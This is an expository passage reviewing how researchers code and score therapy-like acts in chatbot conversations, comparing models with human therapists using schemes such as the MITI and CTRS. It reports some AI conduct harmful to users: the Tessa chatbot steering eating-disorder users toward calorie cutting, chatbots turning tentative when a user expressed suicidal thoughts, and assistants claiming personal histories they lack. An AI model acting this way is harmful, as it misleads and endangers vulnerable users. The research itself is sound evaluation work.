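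A text-only assistant is also harder to classify because it has no voice or body. Northwest University's *Micro skills Classification Form* (2025), a training sheet adapted from Hill's work, lists turning one's body towards the client and intentional silence as exploration skills. A text assistant can do neither. It normally replies to every message, and a pause looks like a slow connection. Stiles had trouble with silence even in speech, because coders could not agree on when a silence had begun or whose it was, and eventually replaced the category with acknowledgment. Acknowledgments are common in spoken therapy, but many would look odd as separate chat messages.

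Self-disclosure is difficult to classify because an assistant can claim a personal history it doesn't have. Northwest University defines self-disclosure as revealing personal information about one's history, credentials or feelings. If an assistant writes "I'm glad you told me that", coders can go by the wording, as they do with reflections. "I used to dread presentations too" has the same form, but the history is invented. Researchers who want to distinguish these cases need a separate code for claims that cannot be true of the speaker. The ten moves have no category for self-disclosure, and the automated coder's instructions put a therapist's own stories under shared understanding.

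### *Move by Move*: models in the therapist's chair

Baldo and colleagues, most of them at the digital health company Sword Health, used the moves to compare AI models with human therapists. The human sessions came from a commercial transcript collection that includes demonstrations made for training. They kept transcripts of cognitive behavioural therapy and closely related approaches, and removed those that illustrated the approach poorly. The human baseline is therefore probably closer to textbook therapy than to ordinary clinical practice.

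Five licensed psychologists who had not helped design the moves each labelled 868 therapist turns from 19 human transcripts. They also labelled 1,752 turns from 36 artificial sessions. An automated coder then made it possible to code more material. It agreed with the psychologists about as well as they agreed with one another.

Three models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.2 and GPT 5.6 Terra, played the therapist in two settings. In the first, a model read a human therapist's session up to a certain point and wrote the therapist's next turn. That turn did not affect what followed, because the model received the human therapist's actual words at the next point. In the second, the model led a whole session with a simulated patient, which another AI model played using one of 40 invented profiles.

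The table shows the percentage of turns that contained each move, averaged across the three models. Agreement is the psychologists' score on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Move | Agreement | Human therapists | Models continuing human sessions | Models leading sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | 0.71 | 27.4% | 64.4% | 46.0% |
| Shared understanding | 0.65 | 56.6% | 18.2% | 44.8% |
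| Skill building | 0.59 | 8.3% | 7.6% | 0.3% |
| Action planning | 0.59 | 4.3% | 4.9% | 6.7% |
| Psychoeducation | 0.58 | 5.4% | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| Goal setting | 0.58 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| Interpretation | 0.45 | 3.4% | 1.6% | 14.3% |
| Challenge | 0.34 | 4.0% | 5.0% | 5.4% |
| Process alignment | 0.33 | 2.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Support for change | 0.19 | 1.8% | 0.5% | 3.2% |

The psychologists agreed most on asking and reflecting, which people do in all sorts of conversations. They agreed much less on challenge, although it is among the more distinctive therapeutic acts. Skill building is an exception because it is both fairly distinctive and fairly easy to recognise. Agreement across all the moves was also lower for sessions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 led without special help (0.52) than for human sessions (0.63). The researchers had limited the models to two sentences per turn, and coders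 would presumably find an assistant's usual long replies harder to classify.

When continuing human sessions, the models asked questions in nearly two thirds of their turns, more than twice the rate of the human therapists. In one example, a client said that a divorce had left her depressed and anxious. The human therapist proposed starting with the depression, while nearly all the models' alternative replies asked another question, such as how long ago the divorce had happened. Baldo and colleagues suggest that the models may ask more questions because they were trained as assistants.

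The researchers' instructions may have contributed to the share of turns with questions. Besides limiting replies to two sentences, they told the models to do one thing per turn (ask a question, reflect or propose a focus) and added that a single question was enough. The models also had to explore topics in depth and avoid wrapping up. These rules favour questions but cannot fully explain the result, because the share of turns with questions fell from 64% to 44% when the researchers kept the rules but made the models select one or more moves from a menu before replying.

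Part of the difference may come from comparing speech with text. The manual counts a therapist's "mm-hm" or "I see" as shared understanding when it shows active listening, and a spoken session can contain many such turns. There is less reason for a model's written turn to consist only of "mm-hm". Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in medium may explain some of their results, but they do not report how many of the human therapists' turns were brief acknowledgements like these. Without that number, it is hard to tell how far the models' low rate of shared understanding reflects a failure to engage with what the client said.

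The extra questions may not be a fault. Stiles was at first convinced that reflections led clients deeper while questions changed the subject, but later wrote of no longer thinking "the world is so simple". In Goates-Jones's study of 26 single sessions, clients were more likely to talk about their inner experience after both reflections of feelings and open questions about feelings. The single category of inquiry covers these open questions as well as factual ones such as "How long ago did the divorce happen?" Baldo and colleagues state that their comparison is descriptive and sets no norm for good practice.

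The near-absence of skill building is more striking. Models used it about as often as humans when continuing human sessions, but in only 0.3% of turns when they led. At about 48 therapist turns a session, that is roughly one turn in every seven sessions. Baldo and colleagues attribute this to models continuing exercises that a human has started but rarely starting their own. The instructions may again have contributed, since teaching an exercise was not among the three things a turn could do. When models chose from the menu of moves, skill building rose only slightly, to at most 2% of moves in the sessions they led.

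The averages also hide differences between models. GLM 5.2 was closest to the human therapists, with an average gap about half that of the other two. GPT 5.6 Terra asked nearly half as many questions when it led a session as when it continued a human one, and it planned actions more often than the other models did. "AI asks too many questions" would therefore be too broad a claim even for this one study.

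### Earlier studies found too few questions

Scholich, Barr and colleagues, in *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, reached nearly the opposite result in 2025. They wrote two scenarios of five or six messages each. In one, a user is caught between a partner and disapproving parents. In the other, a user describes depression and social anxiety and then expresses suicidal thoughts. The researchers sent the messages to chatbots in May 2024, and 17 licensed therapists typed their own replies. The therapists then read and commented on six chatbot logs, one per scenario from each of ChatGPT, Pi and Replika.

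Two raters labelled every message with MULTI codes. On average, the therapists drew out more detail from the user 6.6 times, compared with 3.4 for the chatbots, and made 3.0 suggestions, compared with 7.4. The chatbots also gave more reassurance, affirmation and psychoeducation. Self-disclosure did not differ to a statistically significant degree, with 2.7 instances for therapists and 2.0 for chatbots. This code covers a speaker's feelings during the session, so the raters evidently accepted that software could make such statements. The article does not make clear whether the chatbot averages come from the three chatbots the therapists read or all seven the researchers tested. Either way, they cover both companion apps and general-purpose assistants.

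These counts do not account for length. The chatbots wrote an average of 1,415 words and the therapists 393. Per hundred words, the therapists made more suggestions than the chatbots (about 0.8 against 0.5), and their lead in drawing out detail becomes much larger (1.7 against 0.2). The raw count is probably the better guide to what a user receives, since she gets every suggestion in the reply, but it does not show that the chatbots wrote in a more directive style, sentence for sentence.

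The therapists' comments nevertheless support the general finding. All of them noticed how much advice the chatbots gave, and most complained that the chatbots asked too little about the user's circumstances. The crisis scenario also shows that a chatbot could match a therapist's total number of suggestions but make them at the wrong moments. Therapists said they normally avoid giving directions but become very direct when a client may be suicidal. The chatbots instead gave plenty of directions earlier and became tentative when the danger appeared. Only three of the seven gave a specific emergency number.

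Chiu, Sharma and colleagues found similar results in an older study, *A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists* (2024). They used 13 categories of therapist behaviour to test GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models, all now several generations old. They told each model to act as a professional therapist and compared its behaviour with that of human therapists in sessions that earlier researchers had rated as high or low in quality. GPT-4 offered problem-solving 29 percentage points more often than therapists in the high-quality sessions, and asked about the client's experiences 21 points less often. Therapists in the low-quality sessions differed in the same directions, but by less. Unlike them, the models reflected more than therapists in the high-quality sessions did, especially on clients' needs and strengths.

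### Why the question counts conflict

Telling a model to be a therapist cannot by itself explain why models asked more questions in some studies than in others. Chiu and colleagues assigned their models that role, and the GPT models still asked too few questions. The difference between the other two studies is consistent with an effect of the instruction, since Scholich and colleagues sent the scenario messages without reporting one, while Baldo and colleagues gave a detailed one.

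The studies by Chiu and colleagues and Baldo and colleagues are the most useful pair to compare, because in both, models wrote the next turn in human sessions and also took part in whole simulated ones. The studies still differ greatly in their models and instructions. The models are about three generations apart, and developers may have trained the newer ones to ask more before advising. Chiu and colleagues asked for a conversational style but did not set Baldo and colleagues' limit of two sentences and one act, which forces a model to choose between asking a question and giving advice. Nobody has run the old models with the new instructions, or the new models with the old ones, so it is unknown how much each difference affected the results.

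The choice of human comparison matters at least as much. Scholich and colleagues' therapists were meeting a stranger in text and naturally wanted to know more. They drew out detail 6.6 times in 10 to 12 messages, which is more than half of their replies if the raters counted it at most once per message. In *Move by Move*, Baldo and colleagues' therapists were speaking, often with clients they already knew, and made inquiries in only 27% of turns. The models that led sessions in that study did so in 46%, more often than its therapists but less often than Scholich and colleagues' therapists. The chatbots that Scholich and colleagues found lacking drew out detail in about 30% of their replies, close to the human rate in *Move by Move*. The two studies used different codes, so the percentages are only roughly comparable, but whether a model asks too many questions or too few clearly depends on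 which therapists it is compared with.

Scripted users may have widened the gap in Scholich and colleagues' study. They sent the same next message whatever the therapist had asked, so a therapist who got no answer may have asked again. Simulated patients distort conversations in a different way. In *Move by Move*, the patient model had to send at least 40 messages, question the therapist's suggestions and keep finding new topics. Real users can leave after the first unhelpful question, and many come with a single problem.

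None of this shows how often an assistant asks questions when nobody has given it a clinical role. No human therapist had set the course of the model-led sessions, and only in that sense were they closer to how people use models "in the wild", as Baldo and colleagues describe them. The model still had a summary of the patient's problems, notes from earlier sessions, and instructions describing it as an "AI clinician proxy". The sleepless woman's assistant had none of these. Its reply would have broken both the two-sentence rule and the one-act rule, and it began an exercise at once, which the models in *Move by Move* hardly ever did.

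Scholich and colleagues came closer to testing default behavior, but they used chatbots from May 2024 and users who could not respond to the chatbots' replies. To find out what a current assistant does by default, researchers would have to give it no clinical role, place no special limit on its replies, and code conversations in which the user can answer, change the subject or leave.

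## From coded turns to a verdict on the conversation

After coders have labelled every turn, researchers still have to decide whether the conversation as a whole functioned as therapy. They can calculate the share of turns that contain a therapeutic act, look for one act that marks the conversation as therapy, check whether the acts come in a sensible order, or check whether the user responds to them. These rules can give different answers for the same transcript, even when coders agree on every label.

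### Two rules and one conversation

Suppose a man asks a general-purpose assistant for help with a cover letter. The conversation has 20 turns, 10 of them his. He expresses distress in three of his messages, writing that this is his third rejection in a month, that he dreads opening his email, and that he thinks nobody will ever hire him. The assistant replies to each with a therapeutic act and spends its other turns on the letter.

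| Assistant's turns | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Work on the letter only | 7 | "Here's a shorter opening paragraph." |
| Shared understanding | 1 | "Three rejections in a month would wear anyone down." |
| Inquiry | 1 | "What goes through your mind when an email arrives?" |
| Challenge | 1 | "What in those emails suggests nobody will hire you, and what doesn't?" |

Under a share rule, a conversation might count as therapeutic if at least half of the assistant's turns contain a therapeutic act aimed at the user's distress. Here 3 in 10 turns do, so the conversation does not count. Under a defining-act rule, it might count if the assistant responds to the user's distress at least once with a distinctive technique, such as testing a harsh belief. The assistant does this once, so the conversation counts under this rule.

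Both verdicts are reasonable, because the conversation was mostly about a letter but included a short episode that a cognitive therapist would recognise. The share rule suits researchers who want to know what people mainly use assistants for, and the defining-act rule suits those looking for such episodes.

The rules can also disagree in the other direction. In an annotated ten-turn dialogue from *TherapyGym* (2026), a patient says she always expects something awful to happen, and the model playing the therapist replies that the pattern "hurts because it's consistent". The annotations record warmth and validation in the therapist's replies, but no agenda and no exploration of the patient's expectations. This dialogue would do well on a share rule but fail a rule that required either of the missing acts.

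A defining-act rule is also more vulnerable to coding mistakes. If an automated coder wrongly labels 2% of ordinary turns as challenges, and the mistakes are independent, it will find at least one false challenge in about 18% of conversations with ten assistant turns and 64% of those with fifty. Long chats about spreadsheets would be classified as therapeutic more often than short ones. Requiring two such acts would reduce these errors, but it would exclude the cover letter conversation.

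Researchers who study motivational interviewing, a counselling method that helps people find their own reasons to change a habit, already use shares and ratios to assess conversations. *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* (Ali, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) tested a GPT-4o chatbot on 106 smokers. An automated coder classed 98% of the chatbot's utterances as consistent with the method, compared with 92% for human counsellors in high-quality demonstrations and 48% in low-quality ones. Yet the smokers gave the chatbot 42 out of 50 for empathy, while human health professionals typically score about 46. The chatbot also made 1.3 reflections for every question. It could have reached that ratio by alternating the two or by asking all its questions first, and the paper acknowledges that such ratios ignore timing.

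### The role an assistant enacts

Another approach is to ask which kind of helper the assistant resembles. *AROMA* (Ting, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a distinction from sociological role theory between a prescribed role, which others assign to someone, and an enacted role, which is what the person does. Its example is Tessa, a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association offered in 2023 as a supportive companion. Tessa steered users towards cutting calories and monitoring their weight, so it enacted the role of a weight-loss coach. A general-purpose assistant has no prescribed role as a therapist, which leaves only its enacted role to examine.

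Ting and colleagues condensed Hill's helping skills into four "orientations" and crossed them with two types of support. Nurturant support attends to feelings, worth or belonging, while action-facilitating support gives the person something to act on. This produces eight roles:

| Orientation | Nurturant | Action-facilitating |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | Exploring | Suggesting |
| Repeating back | Reflecting | Formulating |
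| Acknowledgement | Affirming | Relating |
| Advising | Reframing | Directing |

Coders distinguish repeating back from acknowledgement by checking whether the reply would still fit if the user had given unrelated details. "I hear you" would still fit, so they code it as acknowledgement, but they code "You dread opening your email" as repeating back because it would not.

Each coded segment has three turns: the user's message, the supporter's reply and the user's next message. The researchers collected 7,515 conversations from 13 existing datasets in English, Chinese and Japanese, and used an automated coder to label all 99,872 segments. They had checked the coder's orientation labels on only 79 segments, all of which two humans already agreed on. Formulating and relating were so rare that they left them out of their main comparisons.

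Human supporters behaved differently in the three settings. Counsellors spent 49.1% of their turns exploring, 21.5% reflecting and 13.9% affirming. In motivational interviewing, reflecting (35.9%) was almost as common as exploring (36.4%). Peer supporters, who are not professionals, affirmed most often (41.8%), followed by exploring (27.7%) and directing (16.5%).

Affirming has an odds ratio of 5.35 for peer support compared with counselling. Ting and colleagues measured each role against exploring. Peer supporters affirmed about 1.5 times for every exploring turn and counsellors about 0.28 times, and the odds ratio is the first figure divided by the second. Peer supporters' share of affirming turns is only three times as high as counsellors', so the ratio does not mean they affirm five times as often.

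These profiles allow a more informative verdict than "therapy" or "not therapy". For example, an assistant that mostly affirms and directs resembles a peer supporter more than a counsellor. But the profiles overlap heavily, and knowing the setting only modestly improves predictions of a supporter's next role, so a short conversation could easily end up in the wrong group.

AI supporters concentrated on exploring more than human supporters did. Relative to exploring, their odds ratios were 0.09 for reflecting, 0.33 for affirming and 0.55 for directing. Human counsellors reflected about 44 times for every 100 exploring turns, so an odds ratio of 0.09 implies that an AI supporter in similar circumstances would reflect about 4 times. Ting and colleagues interpret the 0.09 as reflecting in fewer than a tenth as many turns, which overlooks that the ratio is relative to exploring.

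Some of this gap may come from giving each turn a single orientation. Ting and colleagues noticed that AI supporters often put a reflection, some validation and a question into one turn. Under their rules, if a turn restates what the user said and then asks something new, and the user answers the question, the turn counts only as asking and the reflection isn't counted. Baldo and colleagues avoided this by allowing several labels per turn, so one turn could count as both shared understanding and inquiry.

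The study also shows how far a model can drift from the role it is told to play. In simulated conversations of 20 supporter turns, Ting and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3 before each turn which role to play. The automated coder found the requested role in 63% to 69% of turns, depending on the setting. When told to direct, the model complied 88.5% of the time early in the conversation but only 25.0% late in it. When told to affirm, its compliance rose from 51.7% to 73.2%. A model's instructions are therefore weak evidence of what it does late in a long conversation.

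Few of these conversations resemble ordinary use of an assistant. Only 204 of the 7,515 come from real users of commercial chatbots. Those users chose to share their conversations publicly, and the researchers kept only the ones about personal issues. In most of the other conversations with an AI supporter, a second model played the person seeking help.

### What sequence adds

Shares and profiles both ignore the order of turns. In the cover letter conversation, the assistant sympathises and asks a question before it tests the man's belief. If it had tested his belief first, every count would be the same, but he would have had to defend his despair before it asked him about it.

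One simple measure of sequence is how often a supporter changes role from one turn to the next. Ting and colleagues found that the role changed in 62% of consecutive pairs of supporter turns when both speakers were human, 36% in conversations they labelled human–AI, and 52% when both speakers were AI. These figures partly reflect how often supporters explore, because a supporter that explores most of the time will change role less often even if it chooses each role at random. Knowing the previous role improved predictions of the next one only slightly.

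Another problem with the 36% figure is that it may include human supporters. In one of the datasets labelled human–AI, the supporters are human and a model has rewritten the clients' side. This dataset has 700 conversations and about 86% of the segments across the three human–AI datasets in the regressions. The regressions have separate terms for supporter and seeker, so they can treat these supporters as human. Ting and colleagues do not state whether they included the dataset in the 36%. If they included all of it, and these counsellors changed role as often as other humans, the average would be at least 53%. So either they left out some or all of the dataset, or these counsellors changed role unusually rarely. The low figure may still be right for AI supporters, but it needs recalculating without the human ones.

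A more demanding measure is whether the supporter's act affects what the client says next. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,300 human peer support chats with other human-based dialogues and eight sets of synthetic ones, in which models wrote both sides. About 95% of the human chats began with the client in a negative mood and 67% ended in a positive one. In CACTUS, a synthetic set written by GPT-4o, 95% began negative and 78% ended positive. But the synthetic clients recovered more smoothly, with their mood changing between neighbouring messages about 21% of the time, compared with 39% in the human chats.

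Gong and colleagues then calculated how much knowing the counsellor's act helps predict the client's next state once the current state is known. This is I(X<sub>t</sub>; Y<sub>t+1</sub> | Y<sub>t</sub>), where X<sub>t</sub> is the counsellor's act, and Y<sub>t</sub> and Y<sub>t+1</sub> are the client's distress (low, medium or high) before and after it. Because a client may improve late in a conversation whatever the counsellor does, the researchers repeated the calculation after shuffling the counsellor's acts among moments with the same level of distress and at the same stage of the conversation, and subtracted the result from the original value.

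The human chats scored 0.039 bits. Conversations that GPT-4o wrote for the same study scored 0.007, or 0.013 when it was explicitly told to write replies that responded to each other. Instructions changed the overall timing of recovery more than they changed this score. In six of the eight synthetic sets, the links between the counsellor's acts and the client's next state were significantly weaker than in the human chats.

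Even the human score is tiny compared with the maximum of about 1.58 bits that three levels of distress allow. The measure can therefore compare large collections but cannot classify a single conversation. The weak association in synthetic dialogues may also come from simulated clients who recover on schedule whatever the counsellor writes, so it does not show that assistants ignore real users.

*When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about real users from an audit of about 47,000 turns. Users of the companion apps Replika and Character.AI donated some of the conversations. In the rest, 110 participants talked weekly for four weeks to GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, with a minimal prompt meant to bring out its default behaviour. This setup is much closer to ordinary assistant use than a simulated therapy session is, although the participants were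 in a study and the chatbot remembered earlier sessions.

The researchers sorted user turns into five states, such as distress with an outside cause, distress without one, and seeking help, and chatbot turns into seven types of response, including advice, follow-up questions and validation. They estimated each chatbot's "response policy", meaning the probability of each response given the user's current state. Their method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers which rewards would best explain the chatbot's behaviour. For most purposes the result resembles a smoothed table of how often each response follows each state, and it predicted responses in new conversations about as well as such a table.

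When users expressed distress without an outside cause, GPT-4.1 gave advice more often than Character.AI (by 25 percentage points) or Replika (by 30). Replika mostly asked follow-up questions. GPT-4.1's questions in response to this kind of distress fell by about 8 points a week, while the mix of states users expressed stayed roughly stable. Boundary-setting, referral and pushback together rose by about 4 points a week, but hardly any of the rise was pushback. Chu and colleagues see this as gradual disengagement. The questions could also have fallen because a chatbot with a memory needs to ask less by the fourth week, as a therapist might.

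About two thirds of the user turns in the audit showed no vulnerability, so a share calculated over all turns mostly describes everyday exchanges. This suggests that it would be better to calculate how often the assistant responds with a therapeutic act when the user is distressed. In the cover letter conversation, that share is 3 out of 3, which changes the share rule's verdict from no to yes.

Chu and colleagues found that a model that used both the user's current state and the chatbot's previous response predicted the next response better than any model that used the user's current state alone.

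### Whether the user takes up the act

After the challenge, the man might write, "Two of them liked my portfolio, so I suppose it isn't nobody." Or he might write, "Can you shorten paragraph two?" The assistant's codes are the same in both cases, but he answers the question only in the first.

Under the coding rules for *Alliance Rupture and Repair in Simulating Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Dialogues* (2026), coders may use the client's reply to identify the purpose of the counsellor's act, but not to judge whether it was effective. Ting and colleagues also use the reply to settle some codes. For example, a mixed turn can count as repeating back if the user confirms the restatement. The same reply then cannot serve as independent evidence that the user took up the reflection.

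Motivational interviewing has well-developed codes for what clients say. *Leveraging Multimodal Self-Consistency Reasoning in Coding Motivational Interviewing for Alcohol Use Reduction* (2026) describes three: statements in favour of changing the behaviour (change talk), statements against changing it (sustain talk), and neutral talk. If a smoker says that cigarettes are expensive and make her cough but calm her down, she has given two reasons to change and one not to, so 67% of her motivational talk is change talk. Among the smokers who used Ali and colleagues' chatbot, the average was 59%, compared with 53% in the high-quality human demonstrations and 23% in the low-quality ones. The smokers were paid to take part, which may have made them more agreeable.

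A high percentage can also come from a talkative counsellor. Under the coding rules in *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (2026), agreeing with the therapist's change talk counts as change talk. If an assistant lists five reasons to stop smoking and the user types "true", coders record at least one instance, although she thought of none of the reasons herself. *Schema-Guided Response Generation using Multi-Frame Dialogue State for Motivational Interviewing Systems* (2025) reports that change talk in professional sessions tends to come from clients' own reflection, while two of the chatbot systems tested may have hindered it by leading with advice. Coders should therefore record what came just before each instance. Change talk is harder to code in text because coders cannot hear whether "I suppose I could try" is a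 promise or a polite refusal.

Coders also need a target behaviour to identify change talk. In a stop-smoking study, the target is quitting. Nobody has set one for the man with the cover letter, so coders would have to decide whether it is applying for more jobs, worrying less or something else.

The Experiencing Scale needs no target, because raters judge only how deeply clients engage with their own feelings. In *Depth of emotional experiencing and outcome in therapy with young people*, Geyer, Lam and colleagues (2024) rated the deepest level that 60 pupils reached in school counselling. Depth in the sixth session accounted for 11.6% of the variation in how much the pupils' distress changed, after allowing for their distress at the start, but depth in the first session did not predict improvement. This matters for assistants because a single chat with a new user is more like a first session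 than a sixth. The study included only pupils who attended at least seven sessions, so it cannot show whether depth predicts improvement for people who leave early.

The scale is also limited as a sign of uptake because raters ignore the therapist's words, so a diary entry could score as highly as a conversation. To connect depth with an assistant's act, researchers would need to compare the user's level before and after the act, and ideally compare that change with the change after ordinary replies.

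Automated coders may make such comparisons practical. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) measured therapists' empathy and clients' self-disclosure and negative emotion in about 2,000 hours of therapy transcripts. It calls the client measures "outcomes", but they describe what clients said in the session, not whether their symptoms later improved.

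### No validated cut-off

None of these studies validates a score above which a conversation counts as therapeutic. They use cut-offs for other purposes. In motivational interviewing, one to two reflections per question indicates a proficient counsellor, although the high-quality demonstrations in Ali and colleagues' study averaged 2.3. Geyer and colleagues required counsellors to score above 3.5 on a six-point scale of adherence to their method. Both cut-offs are for judging how well a counsellor conducts a conversation already assumed to be counselling. Gong and colleagues apply a cut-off to the client's mood, counting the client as recovered in any turn with a distress score of 0.33 or less.

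Researchers who base a cut-off on clinicians' judgements should hide the scores from the clinicians and include conversations with friends, coaches and tutors as well as therapy sessions. They would have to choose the cut-off using some of the conversations and test it on others, then report how often it wrongly counted a friend's kindness as an intervention or missed a brief episode like the one in the cover letter chat. They would probably also need separate cut-offs for short and long conversations, because a long one gives the assistant more chances to produce a defining act.

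## Scoring how faithfully and how skilfully therapy is done

The proficiency cut-offs in motivational interviewing come from schemes that grade the counsellor, unlike descriptive schemes such as Stiles's. Raters using a grading scheme compare the session with a named treatment and score its fidelity to that treatment. Fidelity combines adherence, which is how far the therapist does what the treatment prescribes and avoids what it rules out, with competence, which is how skilfully the therapist does it. A therapist who hands a worksheet to a sobbing client may be adhering to cognitive therapy, but not competently. If the therapist instead spends an hour comforting the client well, the work may be very skilful without being cognitive therapy at all.

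Researchers need fidelity scores mainly for clinical trials, to tell whether a treatment failed because it doesn't work or because the therapists never really delivered it. *Disseminating skills to carers of people with eating disorders* (Macdonald, Hibbs and colleagues, 2014) takes three questions from Miller and Rollnick, the founders of motivational interviewing: whether the intervention contains enough of what it purports to deliver, whether the providers have enough training, and whether they follow the method closely enough for a trial to detect its effect. All three questions assume that the provider set out to deliver a particular intervention.

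### Two manuals for motivational interviewing

The older of the two main manuals is the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC), which dates from 1997. In the version described in *Manual for the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC)* (Miller, Moyers and colleagues, 2008), raters go through a recording up to three times. They first give the counsellor global ratings, which are single scores for the whole session. These run from 1 to 7 and cover acceptance, empathy and the "spirit" of the method, meaning collaboration, respect for the client's autonomy and drawing out the client's own reasons to change. Raters then put each of the counsellor's utterances into one of 15 categories, and finally code what the client says.

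Researchers use these counts to calculate the percentage of responses consistent with the method. They divide the number of responses the method prescribes, such as reflections, open questions and advice given with permission, by the combined number of prescribed and ruled-out responses. The ruled-out responses include confronting, warning and unrequested advice. Ali and colleagues' 98% for their stop-smoking chatbot was a figure of this kind.

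Three passes take a long time, so researchers at the University of New Mexico's addiction research centre, CASAA, derived a shorter scheme, the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI). According to CASAA's *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity (MITI) code 4.2*, raters need only one pass through a 20-minute segment, but they do not score the client's change talk. According to an earlier CASAA manual, the MITI also cannot detect expert or particularly sophisticated use of the method.

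*Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1* (Moyers, Manuel and Ernst, 2015) defines four global ratings from 1 to 5. A rater starts each at 3 and moves up or down. Two technical ratings measure how actively the clinician encourages the client's talk in favour of change and how far the clinician avoids dwelling on talk against it. Two relational ratings measure partnership and empathy. Averaging each pair gives a technical score and a relational score.

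Raters also count ten behaviours, including questions, affirmations, persuasion and two kinds of reflection. A simple reflection adds little to what the client said, while a complex one adds meaning. When a client rages about a third speeding ticket in the family, "You're furious about this" is simple and "This is the last straw for you" is complex. Two summary scores come from these counts:

- Reflection-to-question ratio = all reflections ÷ questions
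- Percentage of complex reflections = complex reflections ÷ all reflections

The manual suggests these thresholds:

| Score | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | 3.5 | 4 |
| Technical | 3 | 4 |
| Complex reflections | 40% | 50% |
| Reflections to questions | 1:1 | 2:1 |

Moyers and colleagues state that the thresholds rest on expert opinion and lack norms or other validity data. Later in the same manual, they say there is enough empirical evidence to keep the old figures for the last two rows, but they do not name the studies. *From Persuasion to Partnership*, a 2026 review of motivational interviewing for vets, attributes the thresholds to expert consensus without mentioning that exception. There are no thresholds for total adherent behaviours (affirming, seeking collaboration, emphasising autonomy) or total non-adherent behaviours (persuading, confronting), because nobody had the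 data to set them.

Trained people often fall short of such cut-offs. Macdonald and colleagues used an earlier version of the MITI to score 22 telephone sessions by 11 coaches who supported families of people with eating disorders. Half the sessions reached the competency cut-off on the global score, 32% reached it on the ratio of reflections to questions, and only 23% reached it on complex reflections.

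### Scoring one reply and a longer conversation

The MITI manual calls a clinician's turn a "volley". Coders can assign each code only once per volley. They give all the reflections in a volley a single code, which is "complex" if any of the reflections is complex.

In the reply to the sleepless woman, the sympathy and the explanation of her fear therefore count as one reflection, probably complex because the assistant added a cause. "What happened last time?" counts as one question. The two instructions, which she did not ask for, count as one instance of persuasion. This is the only non-adherent behaviour, and there are no adherent ones. The ratio of reflections to questions is 1:1, which rates as fair. The percentage of complex reflections is 100% (1 of 1), which rates as good.

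Small changes in judgement would overturn most of these results. A rater who can't decide whether a reflection is simple or complex must choose simple, which would cut the share of complex reflections from 100% to 0%. A rater who sees the instructions as setting up an exercise within the session would not code them as persuasion, because the MITI leaves such statements uncoded. With the MISC, a rater could find three consistent responses (support, a complex reflection and an open question) and two inconsistent ones (unrequested advice and a direct order), for a score of 60% consistent.

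A single reply is too little to score, and Moyers and colleagues suggest skipping the global ratings even for sessions of two to five minutes. Suppose instead that a user spends 20 turns with an assistant discussing how to drink less. A rater gives the assistant global ratings of 3 for encouraging change talk, 4 for not dwelling on arguments against change, 3 for partnership and 4 for empathy. The rater also counts 12 questions, 6 simple and 9 complex reflections, 3 affirmations, 2 attempts to seek collaboration, 1 statement emphasising autonomy and 4 instances of persuasion.

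| Summary score | Calculation | Result | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | (3 + 4) ÷ 2 | 3.5 | Fair |
| Relational | (3 + 4) ÷ 2 | 3.5 | Fair |
| Reflections to questions | (6 + 9) ÷ 12 | 1.25:1 | Fair |
| Complex reflections | 9 ÷ (6 + 9) | 60% | Good |
| Adherent behaviours | 3 + 2 + 1 | 6 | No threshold |
| Non-adherent behaviours | 4 + 0 | 4 | No threshold |

This looks like a passable session, but the volley rules suit people who speak in short turns and can miss a lot in an assistant's long ones. If each of the 12 turns with a question contained three, the user would have faced 36 questions and the ratio would still be 1.25:1.

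### The Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) is usually scored with the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS). Raters score a whole session on 11 items, each from 0 to 6, for a maximum of 66. The usual threshold for competence is 40. Six items cover general skills: setting an agenda, asking for feedback, understanding, interpersonal effectiveness, collaboration and pacing. The other five are more specific to CBT: guiding clients to their own discoveries, focusing on key thoughts and behaviours, having a strategy for change, applying CBT techniques and assigning homework.

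Only the total has to reach 40, so strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. A therapist who is pleasant and organised but weak at CBT can reach exactly 40 by scoring 5 on all six general items and 2 on all five CBT-specific ones.

This matters for *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models* (Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues, 2026), which tested an AI live with human clients. The researchers recruited 65 university students with mild to moderate distress, such as presentation anxiety or perfectionism, and gave each a single 30-minute session with a chatbot. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions but struggle* (Dolan, 2026) describes the set-up. The researchers configured the chatbot to deliver CBT, and a second model tracked the time and the conversation and guided the chatbot from one phase of the session to the next. Trained graduate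 students then rated the transcripts, which averaged 49 messages.

The chatbot scored at least 40 in 30 of the 65 sessions. Its adjusted average was 38.1, compared with 40.3 for human therapists in a meta-analysis of earlier studies that used the same scale. This difference was statistically significant (d = −0.296, or about three tenths of a standard deviation in the humans' favour). The gap was smaller and not significant when the chatbot was compared with only the six studies of high methodological quality (d = −0.083), and the chatbot scored higher than the therapists in five medium-quality studies (d = 0.516).

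The overall comparison covered 17 studies, so the chatbot's deficit must come from the remaining six, presumably the weakest ones. If every study counted equally, human therapists in those six would score about 1.2 standard deviations higher than the chatbot. The raters in those studies may have been lenient, or the therapists unusually good. The comparison with the high-quality studies is the better guide, and there the chatbot scored close to human therapists on this scale.

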